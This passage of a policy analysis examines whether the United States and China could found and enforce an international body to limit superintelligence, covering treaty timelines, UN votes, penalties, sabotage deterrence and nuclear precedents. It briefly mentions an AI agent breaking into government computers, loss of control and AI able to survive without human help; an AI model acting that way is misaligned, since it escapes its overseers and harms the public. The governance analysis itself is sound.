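China sounds more willing. Its foreign ministry said in May that the two countries should work together to promote AI development and improve its governance. But China wants to win customers and partners too. Asia Times (2026) reported that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Chinese commentators expected more American restrictions and argued that these would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

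These aims fit together well. A country that is behind loses less from rules that slow the leader, and partners that use Chinese systems may support Chinese proposals. The concern about safety may still be sincere, since a government can fear a technology and also want a larger share of its market. Thorbecke argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor issue. Letting foreign inspectors count the chips in a Chinese data centre would be better evidence of Beijing's intentions than speeches are.

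### Who gains from a freeze

Huawei has one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the site has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares only these two sites, not the two countries' total computing power.

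With a gap that large, the choice of what to freeze matters a great deal.

| What the agreement does | Who gains compared with the other |
|---|---|
| Caps each country's chips at the present number | The United States, which keeps its lead in computing |
| Caps the size of any training run | China, because the largest American sites lose much of their advantage |
| Makes research public but lets AI advance, as in Plan A | China, because its companies can copy the best methods |

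The advantage would not be total in any of these cases. Under a cap on training runs, for example, American companies could still run far more copies of the permitted models.

Each government's forecast of the computing gap matters as much as the gap's present size. If China's computing doubled every six months and America's every year (illustrative rates), China would close a gap the size of the one between Horinger and Colossus 2 in just under four years. If both governments expected this, the United States would want to freeze the number of chips now and China would want to wait. If both expected the gap to widen, China would want the freeze now and the United States would want to wait. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved at Shenzhen. This is unsurprising, because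 export controls help to determine which forecast comes true.

An agreement can work even if the countries gain unequally, as long as each expects to do better under it than in a race. A country that thinks a race would end in catastrophe should therefore accept even unfavourable terms. The lower a country thinks this risk is, the more the terms matter.

### Governments that know and still refuse

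Sceptics doubt that fear of catastrophe will change policy even when leaders accept the evidence. In the example with a 10 per cent risk of losing control, the United States fully understands the danger but builds superintelligence anyway because it fears a Chinese project more. A leader might also care more about a victory in the next few years than about a disaster that may come after they leave office.

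Events in 2026 give the sceptics some support. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments towards a slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The warning came from people with a great deal to lose from slowing down. Two months later Trump still opposed global rules, though he may have thought the risk was small rather than believed the warning and ignored it.

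Supporters of an agreement reply that shared incidents can change what governments want. An AI agent that breaks into government computers harms a leader now, whereas reading a report only makes the leader aware that loss of control is possible. An incident could also alarm both governments at once, which matters because both will keep racing if only one raises its estimate of the risk.

The OpenAI incident in the summer of 2026 is a weak test of this. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue, when the incident was only beginning, so the incident cannot explain that decision. It might help explain why they added an incident channel in September, but that channel is for handling accidents, and neither government responded to the incident by accepting limits on its own companies.

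History is not very encouraging either. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that the Cold War's false alarms of nuclear attack made governments much more open to arms control. A near miss can also persuade people that the existing safeguards work. An AI accident that killed thousands might have a greater effect, but a government could respond by building stronger AI to defend itself.

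The sceptics are probably right that, while each government thinks the risk is moderate, information alone will not be enough to make the leading AI states join and stay. But a worse accident could still convince governments that the risk is higher.

### Reasons to leave later

Governments may also lower their estimates of the risk. If safety research went well under an agreement, both might cut their estimate from 12 per cent to 8, which would turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Each would then want to race again, even though both would be worse off racing than holding back, because each racer would add 8 per cent risk. An agreement that began with trust alone would therefore need penalties before its safety research had much success.

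Changes in relative power are another threat. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States five tons of battleships each for every three of Japan's. Japan accepted the ratio at first, but came to resent it and left the treaty system in 1936. A permanent limit on China's computing at a small fraction of America's would invite the same resentment. A rule that let the ratio change gradually might last longer, but the United States would be less likely to sign it.

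Elections add to the uncertainty. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that one of the two governments would withdraw, the agreement would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

### A coalition without one of them

If China refused to join, the United States and its allies could still hold back for a while because they would have a lead. If the national gap were as large as the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2, and the coalition stopped adding computing power, China would catch up in just under four years if its computing power doubled annually, or in about two if it doubled every six months. The coalition could use that time for safety research, but it would have less time if Chinese spies stole its models or Chinese researchers found better algorithms. It would also have to keep China from buying chips, so it would need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands,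 South Korea and Japan, which make the chips, memory and machines the industry depends on.

A coalition like this would reduce the number of competitors, but it could lose most of the resulting safety benefit if it also increased the enmity between those that remain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when no team knows its own or its rivals' skill, merging five teams into two cuts the chance of disaster from 80 per cent to 50 per cent. If forming rival blocs also doubled the enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance would be 75 per cent. An alliance that presents itself as a way to defeat China could therefore reduce the risk much less than one that offers China a place.

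A coalition without the United States would be much less likely to succeed. Most of the leading developers are American, and so is the company that designs most of their chips. Taiwan and the other countries that make those chips could in theory refuse to supply the United States or China, but Taiwan relies on American support for its defence. Other countries could still share evidence, prepare for incidents and agree on what they would demand of the two powers.

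The United States is therefore the only country that any effective limit on superintelligence must include. China could stay out for the first few years if the chipmaking countries joined, but a decade-long halt would need China too.

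## Can the organisation be founded in time?

Even if the United States and China both wanted an agreement, they would need time to write and ratify it, and the organisation would then have to hire and equip its inspectors. AI companies would keep working in the meantime, so an organisation that could have helped in 2028 might open too late to make a difference.

### How long agreements take

Supporters of an AI agency often cite the four precedents below. To illustrate the risk of delay, the last column gives the chance that the agreement takes effect before anybody builds a system it was meant to prevent. It assumes an illustrative 20 per cent chance each year that somebody builds one.

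| Agreement | First proposal | Text agreed | In force | Total time | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA statute | December 1953, in a speech by President Eisenhower | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3.6 years | 44% |
| Montreal Protocol | May 1981, when the UN Environment Programme decided to draft an ozone convention | September 1987 | January 1989 | 7.6 years | 18% |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958, by Ireland | June 1968 | March 1970 | 11.4 years | 8% |
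| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968, at disarmament talks in Geneva | September 1992 | April 1997 | About 29 years | Less than 1% |

The starting dates are debatable. Negotiators did not set up a working group on chemical weapons until 1980, and counting from then cuts the total to 17 years.

The IAEA looks fastest partly because it began with modest powers. It had no general right to inspect all of a country's nuclear material until governments accepted such inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first agreement allowing them took effect in 1972, about 18 years after Eisenhower's speech.

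After governments agree on a text, they still have to bring it into force. This took nine months for the IAEA's statute and more than four years for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Two countries can agree on a treaty faster than a hundred can. The American and Russian presidents ordered talks on the New START nuclear treaty in April 2009, and it took effect 22 months later. On the same 20 per cent assumption, an AI agreement reached that quickly would have a 66 per cent chance of being in time. But New START's negotiators could copy from decades of earlier treaties, including tested inspection methods, while AI negotiators have no such treaties or methods to draw on.

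### Ten doublings

METR measures AI progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours.

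If the trend held, the amount of skilled work that models could do would double ten times during a three-year negotiation, from 27 hours to about 14 years. If each doubling took twice as long, it would reach about five months. In either case, rules written for the systems that existed when the talks began would be obsolete when the talks ended.

The trend might not hold, and some critics think it was always somewhat misleading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some early progress was less impressive than it looked. The finding casts less doubt on the recent trend, because difficulty rises fairly steadily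 with task length above 30 minutes.

Errors in METR's time horizons matter little for the timetable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the date at which AI reaches a given level of ability by about four months either way. The analyst could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

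A more serious doubt is whether the trend holds for tasks whose answers a computer can't check. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in programming and mathematics and hard in work such as choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Epoch AI also found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics.

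Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons, meaning the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Horizons estimated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If workplace horizons grew at METR's rate, a 33-fold gap would give negotiators an extra 18 months. Naam argues that OpenAI's horizons grew much more slowly than that between June and October, so negotiators might have far longer.

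That would be reassuring if the main danger were AI that automates research, but hacking skill may follow the faster trend, because an attacker can easily check whether a break-in worked. Progress could also speed up. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI may already have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

A time horizon also can't show when a system would become impossible to control. If that point is fifteen years away, governments could negotiate as slowly as they did over nuclear weapons and still finish in time. If it is three years away, even the pace at which they founded the IAEA would be too slow, and they would only have time for a small or hurried agreement.

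### What governments have asked for

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published the closest thing to an official request for the organisation. Their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. It also calls for mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks, and for governments to share reports of serious incidents.

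The launch text has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. The call remained open to other leaders, and one more country may have joined by the next day, when Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories, though Britain, France and Japan did sign November's Paris declaration, which is mainly about testing.

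The call is only to "explore" an institution, not to negotiate one. It sets no deadline for a draft and does not name anyone to write it. By the table's standards, it is closer to Eisenhower's speech than to the IAEA's statute, but it lacks the offer Eisenhower made to commit his own country.

The next day, however, US President Donald Trump used his speech to the General Assembly to reject any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the United States would watch AI through its own Department of Justice. Earlier that day, António Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to share information about emerging dangers and called for a multilateral framework to manage the risks.

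The Security Council took up the subject on 23 September, at a session that France organised. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, lists the people due to brief it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio. The Council had also invited the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Council can bind states, which the General Assembly generally cannot, but the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution.

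The United States has opposed UN work on AI in votes as well as in a speech. The General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations. At the Assembly's previous session, the United States also opposed a resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. The American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

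In November, Guterres called on governments to agree on a framework for handling the risks within twelve months, with every country included (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet this deadline. None of the four precedents went from proposal to agreed text in a year.

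### What the UN committee voted on

In late November, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on a matter much narrower than AI governance as a whole. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though Russian news reports put the abstentions at 42.

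The draft supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in which all UN members can discuss AI. The General Assembly had already created both. The draft also affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) adds that the draft emphasises technology transfer and digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own technology. The draft would not create an organisation or limit what anyone may build. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

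Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and China, India and Brazil voted for it, as Парламентская газета's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026) reported. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, objected mainly to the procedure.

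Norway, which had launched the September call with Finland, voted against the draft. The vote, 79 in favour and 57 against, is therefore poor evidence of how much support an international safety organisation has. It is better evidence of how slowly the UN would move on anything harder. RAPSI reported that, during the talks, Russia had to answer complaints about starting parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the Dialogue's official summary and giving too much attention to open-source technology. Given these disputes, negotiators would probably take years to agree on a limit on training.

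### China's alternative

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The Chinese government suggested Shanghai for the headquarters. The announced aims were to help countries cooperate on innovation, to coordinate how they govern AI, and to spread its benefits, particularly to the Global South. They did not include inspections or limits on training. Xi Jinping promoted the plan to other Asian and Pacific leaders that November.

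An organisation of this kind can recruit quickly because it offers members technology and asks for little in return. That makes it closer to the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues described than to an agency with inspectors. It could still delay or speed up the founding of such an agency. Governments that receive Chinese systems and training might see less reason to join a stricter body. But if China wanted limits and had already agreed them with the United States, it might use the organisation to bring dozens of other countries into the agreement, which would save years of separate negotiations.

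### Building in stages

The September signatories want UN members to build on existing mechanisms, which is one way to save time. The ozone agreements are the best precedent. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research but accepted no limits on the gases that damage the ozone layer. They began negotiating limits in December 1986 and finished in nine months, partly because they already had a treaty to attach the limits to and scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

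The UN's panel and Dialogue could serve the same role for AI as the Vienna Convention, but they move slowly. The Dialogue's first cycle ended in an 18-page summary, and its next session is on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Universal membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it harder for members to agree on anything of substance.

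Governments can review the two bodies, and perhaps strengthen them, only in 2027 or 2028, according to Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create them. He is quoted in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), and doubts that recent events will change much at the UN in the short run. If a review in mid-2028 led straight to negotiations, and these went as fast as the IAEA's, the organisation would open in early 2032. With a 20 per cent chance of disaster each year from now on, the chance of it opening before a disaster would be 31 per cent.

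Governments can act before the review. Any UN member can propose a resolution at any time, and smaller groups of countries can act without the rest. Stanciuc reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global AI agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, which includes both the United States and China. In Stokel-Walker's article, Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggests that the UN concentrate on problems no country can handle alone, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

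Working in stages produces useful results early, such as trained staff and a common way of reporting accidents. It also makes it easy to stop after the easy stages. Nighat Dad, who served on the UN panel, told Stokel-Walker that the power to slow AI development lies with a handful of companies and the governments that host them. If those governments refuse to use it, more stages at the UN will take time without bringing limits closer.

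### Keeping a text ready for a crisis

Campaigners could instead prepare an agreement that governments would reject today and offer it to them after a disaster. The Chernobyl nuclear accident shows how fast governments can act at such a time. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. On 26 September, governments adopted two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and the other on helping affected countries. The early-warning convention took effect on 27 October, six months after the explosion.

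They could move that quickly because the IAEA already existed and had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The conventions also required governments only to tell each other about accidents and to help if asked, not to close any reactors. An agreement to halt AI training would require far larger sacrifices, so six months is probably close to the best case.

Legal shortcuts could reduce the delay after signing. Governments can apply a treaty provisionally while their parliaments consider it, as they did from 1948 with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. An American president can also join some agreements without the Senate's approval, but the next president can leave just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016 and had left by November 2020.

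The incidents of summer 2026 are a small test of the strategy. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and Anthropic and Google also disclosed safety incidents. On 12 September, Amodei called for companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. The Norwegian and Finnish call followed nine days later. A US-China channel for reporting incidents came later that month. By the end of November, four months after OpenAI's disclosure, governments had made new declarations but had not begun to negotiate a treaty.

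The September signatories asked only to explore an institution, although MIRI's draft agreement had been public since 2025. A larger obstacle than drafting was that the most important government, that of the United States, did not see a crisis in the events that had persuaded Amodei that the companies should slow down. According to Roytburg, Trump responded to Amodei's essay by calling the existential threat a "hoax", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the fears overblown.

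Supporters of the crisis strategy can fairly reply that these incidents killed nobody, whereas Chernobyl caused deaths and spread radioactive material across Europe, so no government could call it a hoax. The summer shows that moderate incidents are not enough, but not what a severe one would do. The most concrete agreement between the United States and China was to set up a channel for reporting incidents, which resembles the first convention after Chernobyl. This suggests that a short agreement on reporting accidents and letting foreign experts investigate them might be adopted long before a halt would. By itself it would remove little existential risk, but it could give negotiators the shared evidence they lacked this summer.

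### What cannot be undone

The crisis strategy also assumes that governments could still restrain AI after the crisis. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that they might not be able to. This MIRI paper, which appeared in August, uses the institute's draft agreement as its model of restraint. It examines fifteen developments that could make such an agreement harder or impossible, and grades how easily governments could reverse each one. These are some of the developments.

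| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; training or publishing a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing AI that can survive without human help |
| Difficult | Chips spreading to untracked owners; chip factories spreading to more countries; society coming to depend on AI |
| Reversible | Companies' political influence; governments' refusal to admit inspectors; a lack of credible penalties |

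Most of the reversible problems are political. A new president can admit inspectors whom the last one refused, but researchers can't unlearn a better training method. Years of diplomatic deadlock could therefore do permanent damage even if it later ended.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a dangerous successor. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it, so governments would have to monitor far more machines. Deleting the model would not remove that need, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and a government that deleted every copy would have no reliable way to prove it to a rival.

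Progress in algorithms also limits the time available. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The MIRI agreement is based on the slower rate. At the faster rate, a model that needs 16 chips now would need only one chip eight months from now. Governments took longer than that to ratify the IAEA's statute.

Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments would find out who owns AI chips, require new chips to report their location, develop ways to monitor chips, and track what the newest models can do. They would also discourage direct chip sales to small buyers, who could rent computing from large data centres instead, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. None of this would halt AI development, so a government that doubts the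 danger could accept it as insurance. The case is weaker for anyone who wants to rely on liability laws or company reporting, which don't require the same control over chips.

These measures cost little, but they could damage diplomatic relations. Many governments want their own chips and factories so that they don't have to depend on American or Chinese companies. The draft that 79 countries supported in November emphasised technology transfer and digital sovereignty, while Barnett's plan would keep chips and the means of making them in few hands. Governments that try to keep a future agreement technically possible may alienate some of the countries whose signatures they need.

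## What happens after a violation, and how comparable bodies have fared

Suppose governments set up the organisation in time, and two years later its inspectors catch a member secretly training a forbidden model. The other members' response matters well beyond that case, because every other government thinking of cheating will be watching.

### When cheating pays

A government that weighs costs against benefits will keep to an agreement if

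G < d × P

where G is what it would gain by cheating, d is the chance that others detect the violation, and P is the penalty. Suppose a secret training run would bring a country $10 billion, and the country would lose $30 billion in trade if caught (illustrative sums, like the others in these calculations). If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching it, the expected penalty is $15 billion and cheating doesn't pay. If their chance is only 30 per cent, the expected penalty is $9 billion and cheating does pay.

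The other members also have to impose the penalty. If they punish only half of the violations they find, the expected penalty falls from $15 billion to $7.5 billion. It would then return only to $15 billion even if inspectors found every violation.

False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a country that might be punished even if it complies has less to lose by cheating. The three layers of checks in the earlier example caught 79 per cent of violations but also flagged a compliant country 14 per cent of the time. Cheating therefore raises the chance of punishment by only 65 percentage points, so a $30 billion penalty deters only as much as a certain penalty of $19.5 billion would. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the economist Thomas Schelling: deterrence requires both a credible threat and a credible promise of restraint if the rival cooperates.

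The simple inequality assumes that a cheat keeps its gains after being caught. That may be true of commercial profits, but a decisive military lead is different. A country that gets one may be able to ignore any penalty, while a country that others stop in time gets nothing. If s is the chance that others find and stop the project before it succeeds, the country will comply if

(1 − s) × G < s × P

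| What cheating would bring | Gain | Penalty if stopped | Chance of being stopped that would deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial advantage | $10 billion | $30 billion | More than 25% |
| A large economic lead | $300 billion | $30 billion | More than 91% |
| A decisive lead over every rival | $10 trillion | $30 billion | More than 99.7% |

No inspectorate is likely to achieve 99.7 per cent. However, G is a cheating government's gain after subtracting the danger to itself. A government that expects superintelligence to escape its control has little or nothing to gain by building it, so a modest penalty may deter it. Penalties are weakest against a government that thinks it can control superintelligence and use it to dominate its rivals.

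Deterrence also fails if the violator can block the penalty. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an AI agreement, can each veto a binding resolution of the UN Security Council, as can Russia, Britain and France. If the penalty depends on the Council, the expected penalty for any of the five is zero, so even a small gain makes cheating worthwhile.

### Penalties short of force

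Taking away a violator's chips would be the most direct response, since it would both punish the cheating and remove the means to do it. The MIRI agreement allows for mechanisms that would let its Executive Council disable chips remotely when the council could not verify compliance. Where inspectors lacked a good enough way to monitor chips, the owner would have to switch them off. But Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably get around current remote monitoring technology, and a government that had decided to build superintelligence would not hand over its hardware at a council's request.

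Other members could instead close their markets to the violator. The EU's AI Act already keeps non-compliant systems out of the EU market, as Scholefield and colleagues point out. As with certification, the threat is weak against the United States or China. Broader sanctions can hurt even large economies, but they work slowly. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme came in July 2015. An AI project could finish long before sanctions worked.

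The MIRI agreement sets short deadlines to save time. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Executive Council called for an inspection of a suspected site, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The Council could then demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

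These deadlines would do little against the United States and China, the Council's two founding members. The Council can order an inspection of a suspected site only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself.

The draft avoids this deadlock by letting any member act alone. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, it must try milder measures first. It must explain its action publicly, stop once the danger has passed, and not seek territory or regime change. The Council reviews the action afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate, but the country under attack would already have broken the agreement and might break this promise too.

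Scher and colleagues reply that states would take such action with or without a treaty, and that spelling out the rules makes misuse less likely. That is plausible for an attack on a small country, but an attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war regardless of the treaty's terms.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that the great powers could deter each other without an international organisation. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each power would threaten to disrupt any rival project that looked likely to give its owner control of the world. A power could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and eventually bomb data centres. Each would expect this response and so would not start such a project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that the simplest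 version needs no treaty, but that more stable versions would include inspections. An organisation could therefore provide the evidence and leave the threats to its members.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the idea against seven conditions for deterrence. A rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing a red line, and others must be able to communicate that line clearly and see when someone crosses it. They must also be able and willing to carry out their threat. The penalty must outweigh the gain, and the rival must care about what it stands to gain and lose. MIRI particularly doubts that the capability exists. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Similar attacks on data centres would probably delay a project without ending it, and a delay is a small loss compared with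 a chance to dominate the world.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from researchers at RAND, an American think tank. The researchers argued that a country would lose much the same thing, its AI programme, whether it stopped voluntarily or was sabotaged. In the second inequality, P would then be little more than the money wasted on the failed attempt, so sabotage would deter only if it was almost certain to succeed.

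Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to race. The country would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would show other countries what it intended. They also reject comparisons with nuclear deterrence, because MAIM relies on striking first, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme, rather than on retaliating after an attack.

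The difference from nuclear deterrence could make AI more dangerous, though. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable the prize must be to justify a nuclear first strike:

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Suppose an attack costs 10 and retaliation would do 1,000 in damage. If the attack has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, the prize must be worth 9,100 to justify attacking. If the chance is 90 per cent, a prize worth 122 is enough. The paper argues that no threat of retaliation would restrain the winner of an AI race, because the winner would dominate its rivals completely. Any deterrence would therefore have to work before the race is won.

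Countries would need to agree on what to attack, and when. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest treating fully automated AI research as a red line. As evidence that vague threats can work too, they note that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly what would trigger retaliation. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over red lines. One said that making a red line more concrete tends to make it a worse measure of the danger it is supposed to represent.

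Sabotage could also become harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects learn to resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM's supporters therefore want countries to leave their data centres vulnerable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead recommend making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would also combine resilience with mutual restraint instead of relying on threats of preventive war. Both approaches might make a crisis less likely to escalate, but a resilient AI industry would be harder to stop if it broke an agreement.

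### Seven precedents

Governments have tried most of these responses on other technologies.

| Case | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | A majority backed the plan | The Soviet Union refused to join |
| Iraq, 1980s and 1990s | Disarmament after a lost war | Detection before the war |
| North Korea, from 1992 | Detection | The response |
| Iran, from 2002 | Detection, then sanctions and a deal | Keeping the deal, and later access for inspectors |
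| Syria, from 2013 | Destruction of the declared stockpile | Punishment for later attacks |
| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1975 | Most states joined | Detection, since nobody had the power to inspect |
| Montreal Protocol, from 1989 | Joining, compliance and the response to a lapse | Prevention of that lapse |

The Baruch Plan came closest to what campaigners want for superintelligence. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, with no veto to protect violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were running, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb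 in 1949. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) notes that test bans and non-proliferation agreements eventually followed. By then both sides had large arsenals. Governments could not wait that long to agree on controls if a single superintelligence could be fatal.

In Iraq, inspectors followed their instructions and still missed a weapons programme. In the 1980s the IAEA checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked secretly on a bomb, partly at a site inspectors regularly visited. The programme was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Inspectors then dismantled it using much broader powers from the Security Council, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted an agreement that gave it more access to undeclared sites in countries that accepted it. Iraq continued to obstruct inspectors, which led to an American and British bombing campaign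 in 1998. The United States was not convinced that disarmament had worked, and it led an invasion in 2003. Investigators then found no active nuclear weapons programme.

The inspectors did much better in North Korea, where they found in 1992 that the country's declaration of its plutonium didn't match their measurements. The IAEA demanded a special inspection the following year, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze its plutonium production for several years. When that deal broke down, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Attacking North Korea could have led to the bombardment of Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. The UN imposed its main sanctions after the test, when North Korea already had the bomb it wanted.

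### Iran and the cost of using force

Iran is the most important case for enforcing an AI agreement, because other countries have tried almost every response to its violations. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how, after informants revealed a secret nuclear programme, the IAEA inspected it, found Iran in violation and reported it to the Security Council. Sanctions brought Iran to negotiate, and under the deal that took effect in 2016 it accepted limits and extensive inspections. The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, but in 2018 the United States withdrew and reimposed its sanctions, and Iran later exceeded the limits.

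Punishing Iran after it had complied gave it less reason to comply again. This undermined deterrence, as Schelling's argument implies it would.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, and Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the June 2025 attacks began (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). Nobody outside Iran can confirm how much is left or where it is. Inspectors have also never seen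 the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). More nuclear sites were hit in a second war that began in February 2026.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador to the IAEA replies that this blames the victim for a disruption the attackers caused, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. Iran has a legal duty to admit inspectors, but because of the strikes, the IAEA can no longer find a stockpile it had been measuring.

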